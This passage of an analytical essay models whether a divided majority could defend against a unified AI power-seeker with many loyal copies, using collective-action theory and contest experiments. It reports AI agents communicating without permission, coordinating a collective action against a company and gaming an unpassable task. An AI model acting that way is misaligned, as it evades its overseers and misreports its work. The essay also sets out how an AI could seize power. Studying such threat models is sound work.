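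The copies didn't coordinate well either. Across the 13 models tested, teams of copies averaged 6.9% of the reward for joint jobs on the hardest setting. Three of the researchers, playing together once, earned 18.9% after using less than a twentieth of the permitted steps. GPT-5.4 was second best at ordinary progress but earned only 4.2% for joint jobs, less than some much smaller models. Even identical copies don't automatically know where the others are or what they have just seen, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when the researchers stopped its copies from sending messages.

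Recognising a copy of oneself doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game, in which players choose each round how much to contribute to a shared pot. They told the models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. This significantly changed how much the models cooperated, and Long and Teplica warn that this effect could increase or decrease cooperation between AI systems in practice.

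AI agents have also acted together on a much larger scale outside games. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating without permission joined a collective action against another company in July 2026. The other 500 didn't necessarily disagree, since the 700 were the vast majority of the agents active in the group at the time. Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model.

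The case shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves without instructions. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would stay united in a struggle for long-term influence. Many of these agents had the same narrow objective, a passing score on a task they couldn't complete legitimately, and a trick that worked for one would have worked for the others, so they had nothing to divide. Agents who had won control of a galaxy would have to decide what to do with it, and copies that had worked well together until then might disagree.

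### The price of a single controller

Putting everything behind one plan is risky even for an actor with no internal disagreements. Suppose any plan has a one in ten chance of failing completely. Seventy holders with one unit each who follow separate plans can expect to lose about seven units. A rival that puts its 30 units behind one plan has a one in ten chance of losing them all. Both sides lose a tenth on average, but only the rival faces a serious risk of losing everything. The holders can also see which plans fail and avoid them.

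The majority loses this protection if all its members rely on the same AI for advice. They may then all make the same mistake at once, without having gained the ability to act together.

A single controller may also lose local knowledge. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods in spring, and a ministry in the capital probably doesn't. AI could reduce this problem. Ngo points out that human language carries much less information than human thought, whereas AI systems could send each other data at an arbitrarily high rate. The controller would still have to use that data well, and a single way of thinking may miss ideas that varied, independent thinkers would have found.

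If these drawbacks grew quickly enough with size, being large would become a disadvantage. Suppose influence grew only with the square root of size. The rival with 30% would then have √30, or about 5.5, against a total of 70 for the seventy separate holders. That would give it about 7% of the influence, less than it would have if it broke itself up.

A power-seeker with many loyal copies could let them try different plans and make local decisions without giving up their common goal, and bring them together only for work that benefits from scale. The drawbacks of central control therefore limit the power-seeker's advantage less than they appear to, as long as the copies stay loyal when they work apart. The members of the majority already have separate plans and local knowledge, but they want different things and have to reach an agreement before they can act on a large scale.

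## Free-riding on shared defence

A member of the majority who pays for soldiers, or for people to watch for hostile AI systems, bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about this problem and was the first book-length study of free-riding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" (quoted in Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, 2001).

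On this view, large groups are at a disadvantage because each member's contribution makes less difference to the result and each member gets a smaller share of anything the group has to divide. Vilfredo Pareto, an earlier economist, gave the example of a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and brings one person a thousand francs. That person will work hard for it, and the thousand will hardly resist. Olson similarly thought that in democracies, tightly organised minorities would get more than their due at the expense of a loosely connected majority.

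He also had an explanation for the large groups that do organise. Some give their members a private benefit, such as the cheaper insurance a union might offer. A defensive alliance could do the same by sharing its intelligence reports only with members who pay.

Finnveden's worry about public goods follows Olson's logic. Suppose the majority acts as one, owns 99 units of wealth to the power-seeker's 1, and has to spend 10 units to keep the risk of extinction low. The power-seeker also wants to survive, but it spends nothing because it can count on the majority to pay. Its share of the total rises from 1% to 1.1%, or 1 unit out of 90. A single expense of this size hardly matters, but if the majority had to spend a tenth of its wealth every decade for a century, and nothing else changed, the power-seeker's share would reach 2.8%.

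The majority could lose far more if its members free-ride on defence against the power-seeker, which can happen even if none of them is selfish. Suppose one foundation records dying languages and another protects wild animals, and both would lose everything they care about if the power-seeker won. With a million dollars, the first foundation could record one more language or slightly reduce the chance of defeat for the whole majority. It counts the full value of recording the language, but only the part of the extra safety that protects languages, so it records the language and hopes that others will pay for defence. The second foundation reasons the same way about its animals, much like Forethought's galaxy owners.

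Good people free-ride on one another because they want different things. If both foundations cared only about languages, each would value the other's safety as much as its own and wouldn't care whose money paid for it, so neither would have this excuse to free-ride.

### A contest with 99 defenders

A simple contest model gives a rough idea of how much free-riding could weaken the defence. Suppose an attacker spends *y*, *n* defenders spend *x* in total, and the defenders win with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Winning is worth *V* to the attacker and *v* to each defender. Each unit of effort costs as much as the last.

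One more unit from any defender raises the chance of victory by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². A defender who thinks only of their own gain stops adding units when that increase, multiplied by *v*, is worth no more than the unit spent, so *vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The same reasoning for the attacker gives *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Together, these give *x*/*y* = *v*/*V*, so the defenders win with probability *v*/(*V* + *v*).

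In this result, total spending on defence doesn't depend on the number of defenders. If another defender joins with the same stake, the others between them cut their spending by as much as the newcomer spends.

Suppose the defenders are 99 owners with one unit each, and the attacker wants all 99 units. Victory is then worth *V* = 99 to the attacker and *v* = 1 to each defender, and the defenders have a 1% chance of winning. In general, if each of *n* defenders would keep *V*/*n*, their chance is 1/(*n* + 1). If the 99 owners acted as one, they would value victory at 99 units, as the attacker does, and their chance would be 50%.

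The divided owners together spend about 0.01 units of the 99 they own, while the attacker spends 0.98. When there are many small owners, the attacker spends roughly as much as one of them owns. If eight billion people owned equal parts of the world, a power-seeker in this model could take all of it with near certainty by spending about as much as one person owns.

That is hard to believe, partly because the formula lets one side win everything by spending any amount, however small, if the other side spends nothing. A real attacker has to get past locks, borders and existing armies. If the majority had inherited defences worth 9 units, an attacker with one unit to spend would win at most one time in ten, even if nobody added to those defences.

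The formula also lets the attacker spend as much as it likes. Against a united majority, the attacker would want to spend 24.75 units, but Christiano's power-seeker owns only one. The table gives the defenders' chance of winning with and without this one-unit limit.

| The majority | Attacker can spend any amount | Attacker has one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 99 equal owners who care only about their own shares | 1% | 1% |
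| 99 equal owners who give one another's shares a weight of 0.1 | 10% | 70% |
| One owner with 50 units and 49 owners with one each | 34% | 86% |
| All 99 units acting as one | 50% | 90% |

In the second row, each owner cares a tenth as much about another owner's share as about their own. If this weight is *a*, victory is worth *v* = (*V*/*n*)(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) to each owner. With 99 owners and a weight of 0.1, that is 10.8 units instead of 1, made up of 1 unit for the owner's own share and 0.1 for each of the other 98. Adding more owners no longer ruins the defence, because the chance of winning levels off at *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 9%, even against an attacker with no spending limit.

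Mild dislike has an equally large effect in the other direction. If each owner gave the others' shares a weight of about minus 0.01, the displeasure of seeing 98 others keep their wealth would cancel the benefit of keeping one's own, and nobody would pay for defence.

The third row shows a majority with one large member. With linear costs and unequal stakes, the owner with the most to lose provides all the defence. Here the large owner would put up about 6 units against an attacker with one. If the defence holds, that owner's share of the majority's wealth falls from 50.5% to about 47%, and the small owners gain relative to it. A majority with one very large member could therefore be much safer than a majority of equals, although the large member's values would lose some influence relative to the others'.

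The 1% therefore depends on the owners being small, roughly equal and nearly indifferent to one another, and on their having little defence in place already. It also depends on what they stand to lose. If defeated owners would lose their lives as well as their property, and each valued their life at ten times their property, *v* would rise from 1 to 11. That is slightly better than the second row of the table.

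### When effort gets harder

The assumption of linear costs also counts against the defenders. A volunteer gives up an evening's television for the first hour of guard duty, but by the twentieth hour in a row is losing sleep. Suppose instead that the cost of effort is half its square, so that each extra unit adds more than the last.

Each defender now stops adding effort when *vy*/(*x* + *y*)² equals *x*/*n*, the effort that one defender is making. The attacker stops when *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² equals *y*. Together these conditions give (*x*/*y*)² = *nv*/*V*. If each defender would keep *v* = *V*/*n* by winning, the two sides make equal efforts and the defenders win half the time without coordinating. If 99 defenders act as one, *x*/*y* rises to the square root of 99, about 9.95, and they win with a probability of 91%.

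The larger side benefits from spreading the work among its members. A lone attacker has to bear 99 times the burden to match the defenders' total effort.

Esteban and Ray worked out when this advantage outweighs free-riding. In their model, any number of groups compete for a prize, and each member chooses their own effort. The result depends on two numbers. The first is the percentage by which the burden of an extra unit of effort rises when a person's effort rises by 1%. It is 0 if the total burden grows in proportion to effort and 1 if it grows with the square of effort. The second is the fraction of each member's gain that is public within the group, meaning that it doesn't shrink when more people share it. Larger groups are more likely to win if the two numbers add up to more than one.

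If costs rise with effort to the power 1.5, for example, larger groups do better when more than half of what each member gains is public. With quadratic costs, any public part is enough. If the prize is entirely private and costs are exactly quadratic, group size makes no difference, which is why the 99 free-riding defenders had an even chance and nine would have had the same.

The public part of the gain from victory can look small for the group as a whole but large to each member. If victory would let 99 owners each keep one unit of property, and would also give each of them a shared benefit worth one unit, half of each owner's gain would be public. If a thousand times as many owners divided the same property, and the shared benefit were still worth one unit to each, almost all of each owner's gain would be public.

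Some everyday facts support Esteban and Ray against Olson. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if small groups were more effective. Lobbies tend to make broad appeals, whereas on Olson's argument the very poorest, for instance, should lobby separately and argue that the slightly less poor don't deserve help. The sociologist Pamela Oliver also thought that Olson's claim about group size fails under close analysis. She thought the main issue was jointness of supply, meaning that serving one more person costs nothing extra. A sea wall costs the same whether it protects fifty houses or a hundred, and a hundred households can pay for it more easily.

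Being more likely to win doesn't make each member better off, however. Esteban and Ray found that when the prize is entirely private, members of larger groups always end up with less than members of smaller ones, because they divide it among more people.

Esteban and Ray gave two reasons to expect contributing to get harder the more a person gives. A person who gives time runs out of hours, and a person who gives money may not be able to borrow more, so each further contribution takes away something they need more than the last. They thought both reasons were weaker for the rich, who can pay others to do the work. This would explain why campaigns for tariffs often come from small, narrow groups, while campaigns for welfare programmes involve large ones.

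A majority that relies on AI for its defence may resemble a rich lobby. An owner who wants twice as much defence can rent twice as many AI workers, and if the price per worker stays the same, the cost roughly doubles. Because owners don't tire as they contribute more, the majority gains nothing from spreading the work across many of them.

A power-seeker with many copies could also divide its work among them. If it has 99 equally capable copies, each has to make only a ninety-ninth of the effort. The next table compares the defenders' chances at different costs, assuming that the attacker can spend any amount.

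| Cost rises with | Defenders free-ride, attacker works alone | Defenders free-ride, attacker has 99 copies | Defenders act as one, attacker works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Effort to the power 1.5 | 18% | 4% | 82% |
| Effort squared | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| Effort cubed | 82% | 18% | 96% |

Rising costs make up for the defenders' free-riding only if the attacker has fewer agents than they do. With 99 copies on the attacker's side, the defenders' chance of winning falls from 50% to 9% in the quadratic case. If the defenders also acted as one, the sides would be equal and each would win half the time, however steeply costs rose.

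Esteban and Ray's result is therefore less comforting for a majority facing a power-seeker with loyal copies than for a present-day trade union. But the power-seeker would still have to buy or build the machines that run its copies, and if it had 1% of the world's resources, it might not be able to afford as many as its opponents could.

### Weak links and best shots

So far every unit of defence has counted equally, whoever contributed it. Roman Sheremeta's review of experiments, *Behavior in Group Contests* (2015), describes two other cases. A group's performance depends only on its worst member in a weakest-link contest, and only on its best member in a best-shot contest.

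In a weakest-link defence such as a city wall, the weakest stretch determines the strength of the whole. Suppose 99 owners each guard one stretch, and the wall's strength is 99 times that of its weakest stretch. If all the stretches are equally strong, an owner who spends one unit less weakens the defence by 99 units. With linear costs, the owners could each spend a quarter of a unit and win half the time, as they would if they acted as one. None of them would gain by spending less.

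But the owners could also get stuck with a low wall. If one of them builds nothing, the others have no reason to build either. A power-seeker would only have to bribe, deceive or defeat the weakest owner. Keeping a dangerous weapon design secret may be similar, since one careless holder could leak it. In such cases, a single poor, incompetent or indifferent member is a bigger worry than free-riding.

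The search for a vaccine is closer to a best shot, because once one laboratory succeeds, the other attempts hardly matter. Each owner would rather someone else ran the laboratory. With linear costs, 99 equal owners would win only 1% of the time, as in the ordinary contest, where a single contributor was already enough. With quadratic costs, their chance of winning would fall from 50% to 9%, because they would lose the benefit of spreading the work. A best-shot defence needs one member with enough at stake to pay for the whole defence.

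Sheremeta tested all three kinds of contest in an earlier experiment. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak ones. Groups made the most effort when all contributions counted equally, though some members still free-rode. There was almost no free-riding in the weakest-link contests. In the best-shot contests, the strong players made most of the effort while the weak ones free-rode, and the strong players sometimes earned less as a result. In later weakest-link experiments, most groups cooperated very well once their members could talk to each other. This result may not carry over to a large alliance, because three people can agree on a level of effort more easily than 99 can.

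### What people do in experiments

People free-ride much less in experiments than the contest model predicts. In an early test in an orange grove, Ido Erev and colleagues paid some pickers for their own oranges and others for an equal share of their team's total. They gave a third group, also in teams, a bonus for beating a rival team. Pickers produced 35% more when their teams competed. Their output also tended to rise over time, while the output of the other two groups fell.

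In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010), players chose how much to spend on a contest, either alone or as members of a group. Theory predicted that group size would not affect total spending. The formula above implies the same when each member gets the same prize regardless of group size, because total spending then depends only on *v*. But groups spent considerably more than individuals, and both spent more than predicted. According to Sheremeta, groups of four in this experiment and a similar one spent up to five times the predicted amount, and hardly anyone free-rode. Spending rose further when members could punish one another.

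Larger groups also won more often than smaller ones in every experiment Sheremeta found that compared them. Tamar Kugler and colleagues had groups of three compete against groups of five. When the winning group split the prize equally, each member of the trio stood to gain a third of it and each member of the larger group a fifth. In theory, each member of the trio would spend 7.8 and each member of the larger group 2.8, so the trio should have won five times out of eight, but the group of five was more likely to win.

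An older experiment by Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein, also with three players against five, helps to explain this. Each player could contribute everything or nothing. Members of the larger group contributed less, as Olson would have expected, but there were more of them, and their group still won more often.

*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* extends this to bigger groups. Its experiments had up to 100 participants, and the large groups still provided a public good even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites older experiments in which people became less willing to cooperate as their group grew. The evidence on group size is mixed for public goods in general, but more favourable to large groups when they have an opponent.

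These experiments mostly match one group against another, or a group against a single person with fewer resources. The power-seeker is more like a single person with a whole group's resources. Kugler and Bornstein came closer to this case by giving individuals the role of a group, and these individuals were usually more likely to win against a real group. This suggests that division still puts experimental groups at a disadvantage, even though their members are generous.

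Defenders may have an advantage that these symmetrical contests leave out. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* used a version of the attacker-defender contest with people from 51 countries. Each player started with 10 units, worth ten minutes of the average wage in their country. Both players secretly decided how much to put into a pool, and lost whatever they put in. If the attacker put in more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had kept. Otherwise, including in a tie, the defender kept it.

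The same contest can be played between groups whose members choose their own contributions. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict*, found that attackers succeed less often than defenders because they find it harder to coordinate. They saw this pattern among laboratory groups, companies, nation states and predators that hunt in groups. They suggested that evolution and culture may have favoured the ability to cooperate in defence over the ability to do so in conquest.

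*Political games of attack and defence*, a later review, reports that attackers win about 30% of conflicts between groups. Free-riding is a worse problem for attacking groups than for defending ones, and defenders identify more strongly with their group.

This offers some encouragement to a majority that only wants to keep what it has. But the attackers in these experiments were groups, and part of their difficulty was getting their own members to contribute, a problem a unified power-seeker wouldn't have. The review gives a similar success rate of about 30% for single attackers against single defenders, so the defenders' advantage doesn't come entirely from divisions among attackers. Some of it may come from the rules, since defenders win ties and have more to lose. Neither comparison covers a single attacker against a divided group of defenders, which is the case of concern here.

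The advantage also depends on the attackers' circumstances. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, people contributed more to defence than to attack, and more to each than theory predicted. When attackers faced an unpredictable environment, their average contribution to attack rose from about 7.8 to 11.0. Unpredictability had little effect on contributions to defence.

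### Why people pay, and whether the majority would

Sheremeta discusses three kinds of explanation for this unexpected spending. One is that people are too competitive even when they compete as individuals, with median overspending of 72% across 30 such experiments. They may enjoy winning for its own sake, care about finishing ahead of others, or make mistakes. Another is that people are kinder than the theory assumes, as they are in ordinary public goods games, where they often contribute out of altruism or a sense of fairness.

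The third is that conflict makes people generous to their own side and hostile to the other, which researchers call parochial altruism. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured people's concern for others in one game and their spending on conflict in another, and concluded that parochial altruism was behind the group conflicts they observed. Sheremeta is more cautious, noting that most studies show kindness towards one's own group but hostility towards outsiders is less common, and citing a broad review that found mixed evidence.

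Of these reasons for contributing, mistakes might be the first to disappear among the owners of the future. An owner with a capable AI adviser would know almost exactly how little their contribution changes the outcome. If people in laboratory experiments contribute partly because they haven't worked this out, better advice would leave the majority worse defended. Contributions would also depend heavily on what the advisers recommend. Gerald Eisenkopf found that members of competing groups followed a leader's advice about how much to contribute, especially when the leader's pay didn't depend on the result. An adviser that people trusted to be impartial might therefore raise contributions, if its owner let it consider more than the owner's private gain.

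Members of the majority might also feel less like they are on the same side than participants in an experiment do. Participants are told which group they belong to, and little divides them, whereas some members of the majority may dislike each other's plans. But the majority would share an obvious enemy, which seems to help in experiments. People unite more readily to defend than to attack, and a threat to everyone's life might unite them more than the few minutes' wages at stake in an experiment.

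The enjoyment of winning helps the majority less if its opponent enjoys winning too. Both sides would then spend more without changing their chances, like the two parties to a lawsuit. Timothy Cason and colleagues found that groups consistently chose to let their members talk to each other, even though this made the contest fiercer and left the groups with less.

The form the generosity takes also matters, because multiplying a very small contribution still leaves it small. In the linear contest with 99 equal owners, the defenders together should spend about 0.01 units against the attacker's 0.98. If they spent five times as much, as the most generous groups of four did, and the attacker didn't react, their chance of winning would rise from 1% to only about 5%.

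But people may give a fraction of what they own because it seems fair, rather than a multiple of the selfish amount. If each of the 99 owners gave a tenth of their wealth, they would raise 9.9 units. A power-seeker that owned one unit and spent all of it would then lose about 91% of the time. Because the majority is so much richer, modest giving would protect it almost as well as perfect unity.

The experiments with 100 participants are some evidence for this more hopeful view, since people kept contributing when their own effect was close to nothing. But the sums were small and the experiments short. A tenth of one's wealth is a lot to give up, and a long struggle would give people many chances to notice who wasn't paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they resent others who benefit without paying, even when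 contributing would be worth it for them. An owner who gave a tenth for ten years, then learned that half the others had given nothing, might well stop.

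## Bargaining over who pays

Owners who would all gain from a joint defence could meet, agree on what each will pay, and sign a contract, instead of deciding separately how much to contribute. Many economists would expect this to work because of the Coase theorem.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) starts from the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists thought the factory's owner should be liable for the damage. Coase pointed out that the two sides could also bargain. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) gives an example with a steel mill that pollutes a laundry. At full output, the mill earns 1 and the laundry earns nothing. At half output, the mill earns 0.75 and the laundry 0.5, so together they earn 0.25 more. If the laundry pays the mill 0.375 to halve its output, each gains 0.125.

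The theorem generalises from cases like this. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) state it as the claim that voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. They add that most economists believe it, although nobody has proved it in full generality. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found its meaning still ambiguous and controversial, and worked out a version that holds as a matter of logic.

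Free-riding can arise in a joint defence, but Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that it could never arise in Coase's own examples, which all involved two parties, one of whom harmed the other.

### Hidden valuations

It seems fair that the owners who gain most from the defence should pay most. But each owner alone knows how much the defence is worth to them, and one who understates it gets a smaller bill.

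In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that even two parties can't fully overcome this problem. In their model, one person owns an object that another might buy. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range of values it might have for the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in their ranges, which overlap, so there may or may not be a price that suits both. Both traders care only about their average gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

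The proof covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. Whatever the rules are, a broker could ask both traders for their true values and then make the moves they would have made themselves. Neither would gain by lying to the broker, so it is enough to study procedures in which traders have no reason to lie.

The same mathematics applies to two allies who are considering a wall that costs 1. Suppose each values the wall at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. They should build it whenever their values add up to more than 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation for a buyer and a seller implies that, under the best possible procedure, the allies build the wall only when their values add up to at least 1.25.

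A simple procedure achieves this. Each ally secretly offers a contribution, they build the wall if the offers cover its cost, and they share any excess equally. In equilibrium, each offers two thirds of what the wall is worth to them, plus a twelfth. If it is worth 0.6 to each, both offer about 0.48. The offers fall just short of the cost, so they don't build the wall, even though it would have been worth 1.2 to them together.

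The allies fail to build about 44% of the walls worth building. But these walls have the smallest benefits, so the allies lose only about 16% of the total gain.

An outsider could solve the problem with a subsidy, but it would be expensive. To get an ally to report their value honestly, the procedure can charge them only the part of the cost that the other ally's value doesn't cover. If each values the wall at 0.6, each would pay 0.4, leaving them 0.2 short of the cost. The subsidy would have to cover that 0.2, which is the allies' entire net gain from building the wall.

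The result has exceptions. If everyone knows that the wall is worth at least half its cost to each ally, they can split the cost evenly. Garratt and Pycia (2014) also found in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is possible under different assumptions about how people value money, provided that their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

Larger groups do much worse. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. When the group should say yes, the chance that it does falls towards zero as the group grows, under very mild further conditions.

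For example, suppose that a defence costs 2 per owner and is worth either 1 or 5 to each, with equal chances. Two owners can handle this. If both claim 5, they pay 2 each. If only one does, that owner pays 3 and the other pays 1. If neither does, they don't build it. An owner who values the defence at 5 and admits it gains 2.5 on average. Claiming 1 would cut the bill but risk losing the defence, and would bring an average gain of only 2. Both owners are therefore honest, and they build the defence whenever it is worth having. (This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the owners' values can't fall anywhere in between.)

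With a thousand owners, the defence costs 2,000 and is almost certainly worth about 3,000 to them in total. But a single false claim now hardly affects whether they build it, so an owner who values it at 5 will claim to value it at 1 unless telling the truth adds hardly anything to their bill. Owners who really do value it at 1 will veto any plan that charges them more than that. The group can therefore raise little more than 1,000, about half of what it needs.

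A group can fail to agree on a defence even when everyone knows it is a good idea. Mailath and Postlewaite gave an example in which everybody knows that agreement would be efficient, yet the probability of reaching it goes to zero as the group grows.

The result depends on the veto. If a government could tax all thousand owners 2 each, it would raise the full cost, although those who value the defence at 1 would lose. The result also depends on the owners' valuations being independent, which seems doubtful when they all face the same enemy. News that the power-seeker is more dangerous than they thought would make the defence more valuable to everyone. If it became clear that nobody valued the defence at less than 3, each could pay 2 and all would gain.

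### Staying away from the table

When every member has a veto, nobody can free-ride by walking out, because that would cancel the defence. But a real alliance would probably not give up its defence because one member refused to join. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked what makes an agreement voluntary. People first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. This can make an agreement fail even if the participants know each other's values and bargain perfectly.

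Suppose that ten holders would each gain 1 from a defence that costs 4.5. Those who join the alliance split the cost equally, and they build the defence only if each member's share is less than 1, which requires at least five members.

| Members | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
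| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | no outsiders |

If all ten join, each gains 0.55, but any one of them could leave and gain 1. If exactly five join, nobody wants to change their decision. Each member is pivotal, meaning the defence would fail without them, and the outsiders already benefit without contributing. The outcome is efficient, since the group has its defence, but the five members provide all of it. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one person joining alone would change nothing.

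There are 252 ways to choose the five members, and every holder would rather stay out. If the holders have no way to settle who joins, each may decide more or less at random. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every holder joins with the same probability, one that makes joining and staying out equally attractive. A holder who joins gains 0.1 if exactly four of the other nine join, but pays up to 0.75 for a defence they would have had anyway if five or more do. The equilibrium probability is therefore about 0.11. At least five holders then join only about 0.3% of the time, although the defence is worth more than twice its cost.

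Making the defence worth more to the group doesn't necessarily help. With twenty holders and the same cost of 4.5, the chance would fall to about 0.09%.

Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even a very small transaction cost of taking part can eliminate the efficient one. The mixed equilibrium in the ten-holder example would also break down if attending the meeting cost each holder as little as 0.0002, a five-thousandth of what the defence is worth to them. Nobody deciding in this way would then attend.

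Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the mixed equilibrium. Ellingsen and Paltseva find it unclear why the players couldn't coordinate on an efficient outcome instead. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, defend it by arguing that identical countries have no obvious way to decide which of them will join a treaty. The random choices can also represent small differences between the players that they can't see in one another.

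Hong and Karp discuss a standard model in which climate treaties achieve least when cooperation would be most valuable. Each country can cut its emissions at a cost, and every country gains 1 from each cut. Treaty members make cuts only if their combined gain from each cut covers its cost. At a cost of 3.2 per cut, four countries join, but at a cost of 1.1, only two do. Random joining can reverse this pattern when costs are very low. With ten countries and a cost of 1.1, each joins about 35% of the time, so three or four join on average.

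One reply to Dixit and Olson is that their example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The owners of a defence that protects everybody have no right to exclude outsiders, so their property rights are incomplete. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore looked at goods whose owners can exclude people. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8.

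But suppose family A refuses to take part, knowing that it can negotiate for access later. Once family B has a cable, the families will split the value of A's access equally. Family B then does best to buy the poor cable, which leaves it with a gain of 5. Family A gains 10, more than it would have gained by cooperating. (One of the two economists used to rent a house on a similar island near Stockholm, where the landlord refused to share the cost of a cable with the only neighbour.)

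An alliance that can refuse to protect outsiders faces the same difficulty. The threat to refuse is useful before the defence is built, but afterwards the members gain by selling protection to anyone who stayed out. If outsiders expect good terms, they have less reason to join, and the members have less reason to build a good defence.

### Meeting again

So far the holders have had only one chance to join. Okada argues that outsiders may join later if the first agreement is inefficient. In his example, four players each have an endowment *M*, and every unit that one of them contributes to a public good brings 0.4 to each player. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 1.6*M*. If one stays out, that player finishes with 2.2*M* and the other three with 1.2*M* each. The total is then 5.8*M* instead of 6.4*M*, so all four can gain if the free-rider joins and they share the extra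 0.6*M*. An equal split would give the free-rider 2.35*M* and the others 1.35*M* each.

A player who could hold out in this way would do much better than the rest. But Okada proved that if talks are unlikely to break off between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everybody joins at once and nobody gains by holding out. Under a further condition, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on who has joined and what they have agreed so far. Okada assumes that players know each other's values and can write binding contracts for free.

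The holders can credibly refuse to build without everyone only if they lose little by waiting. Suppose ten holders agree to build only when all ten are present, and to meet again if someone is missing. If nine turn up, they could build immediately and gain 0.50 each, or wait for the tenth and gain 0.55. They will wait only if the delay reduces that 0.55 by less than about 9%. Otherwise they will build without the tenth, who can foresee this and stay away. With a hundred holders and a defence costing 45, one missing member hardly changes anyone's share of the cost, so the other 99 will wait only if the delay reduces their gain by less than about 0.8%. An assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough others sign, would have to stop the group from building without the missing member.

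Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, studied groups that repeatedly lobby for tariffs. An earlier version of their model had shown that even a large group could keep cooperating. When they added a small fixed cost of taking part, cooperation had to break down in large groups. But it didn't have to break down in a version where people valued the public good directly, even though they still had to divide it.

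People do better in experiments than Dixit and Olson's theory predicts. In Hong and Lim (2016), groups playing Dixit and Olson's game fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially when there were more players. Okada cites an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. The players were reluctant to go ahead without everyone, and about 75% of the institutions they set up included all four.

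In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found results closer to the pessimistic theory when people could choose whether to join. When everyone had to negotiate over the smallest contribution that all would accept, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. A majority couldn't rely on this if no one could make its members take part.

### Disagreement about the terms

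Even if all ten holders attend and are honest, they have to divide the bill. They would all gain from any division in which nobody pays more than 1, but each will prefer a division that favours them. A rich owner might propose equal payments, while a poor one proposes payments in proportion to wealth. An owner who lives far from the power-seeker might say that those nearby should pay more. Each of these rules has some merit, and people who disagree about ethics may well disagree about fairness too.

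Under ideal conditions, the holders of good values would still settle quickly. In Okada's basic model, a player chosen at random proposes a contract, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. After each rejection, the talks may end. The players can foresee where haggling would lead, so they agree at once. Players more likely to be chosen as proposer get a larger share of the gain.

Private information makes delay more likely. An owner who doesn't need the defence much can wait, so owners who do need it may also wait, hoping others will believe they don't. Battaglini and Palfrey note that international agreements often begin with a few countries and take years to attract enough others. Waiting lets people find out whether a cause has support before they commit, but it also gives each person a reason to let others go first.

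If the power-seeker is growing, years of talks could leave the majority facing a much stronger opponent. Suppose the power-seeker starts with 1 unit of resources and the majority with 99, and the power-seeker's holdings double every year while the majority's stay the same. The power-seeker would have about 7% of the total after three years and about 24% after five.

The loss from delay is also shared, so each owner has too little reason to avoid it. Suppose 99 equal owners together lose one unit for every month they fail to agree, or about 0.01 each. If stalling for a month cuts one owner's contribution by 0.1, that owner gains about 0.09 overall, although the group loses ten times as much as the owner saves.

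In simple cases, one party can also pay another to accept a worse deal, as when the laundry compensates the steel mill. But some people won't compromise their values for money. If the joint defence needs a vaccine tested on monkeys, an owner who thinks such tests are wrong may refuse to approve them for any amount. The alliance might then have to use a slower method or do without that member.

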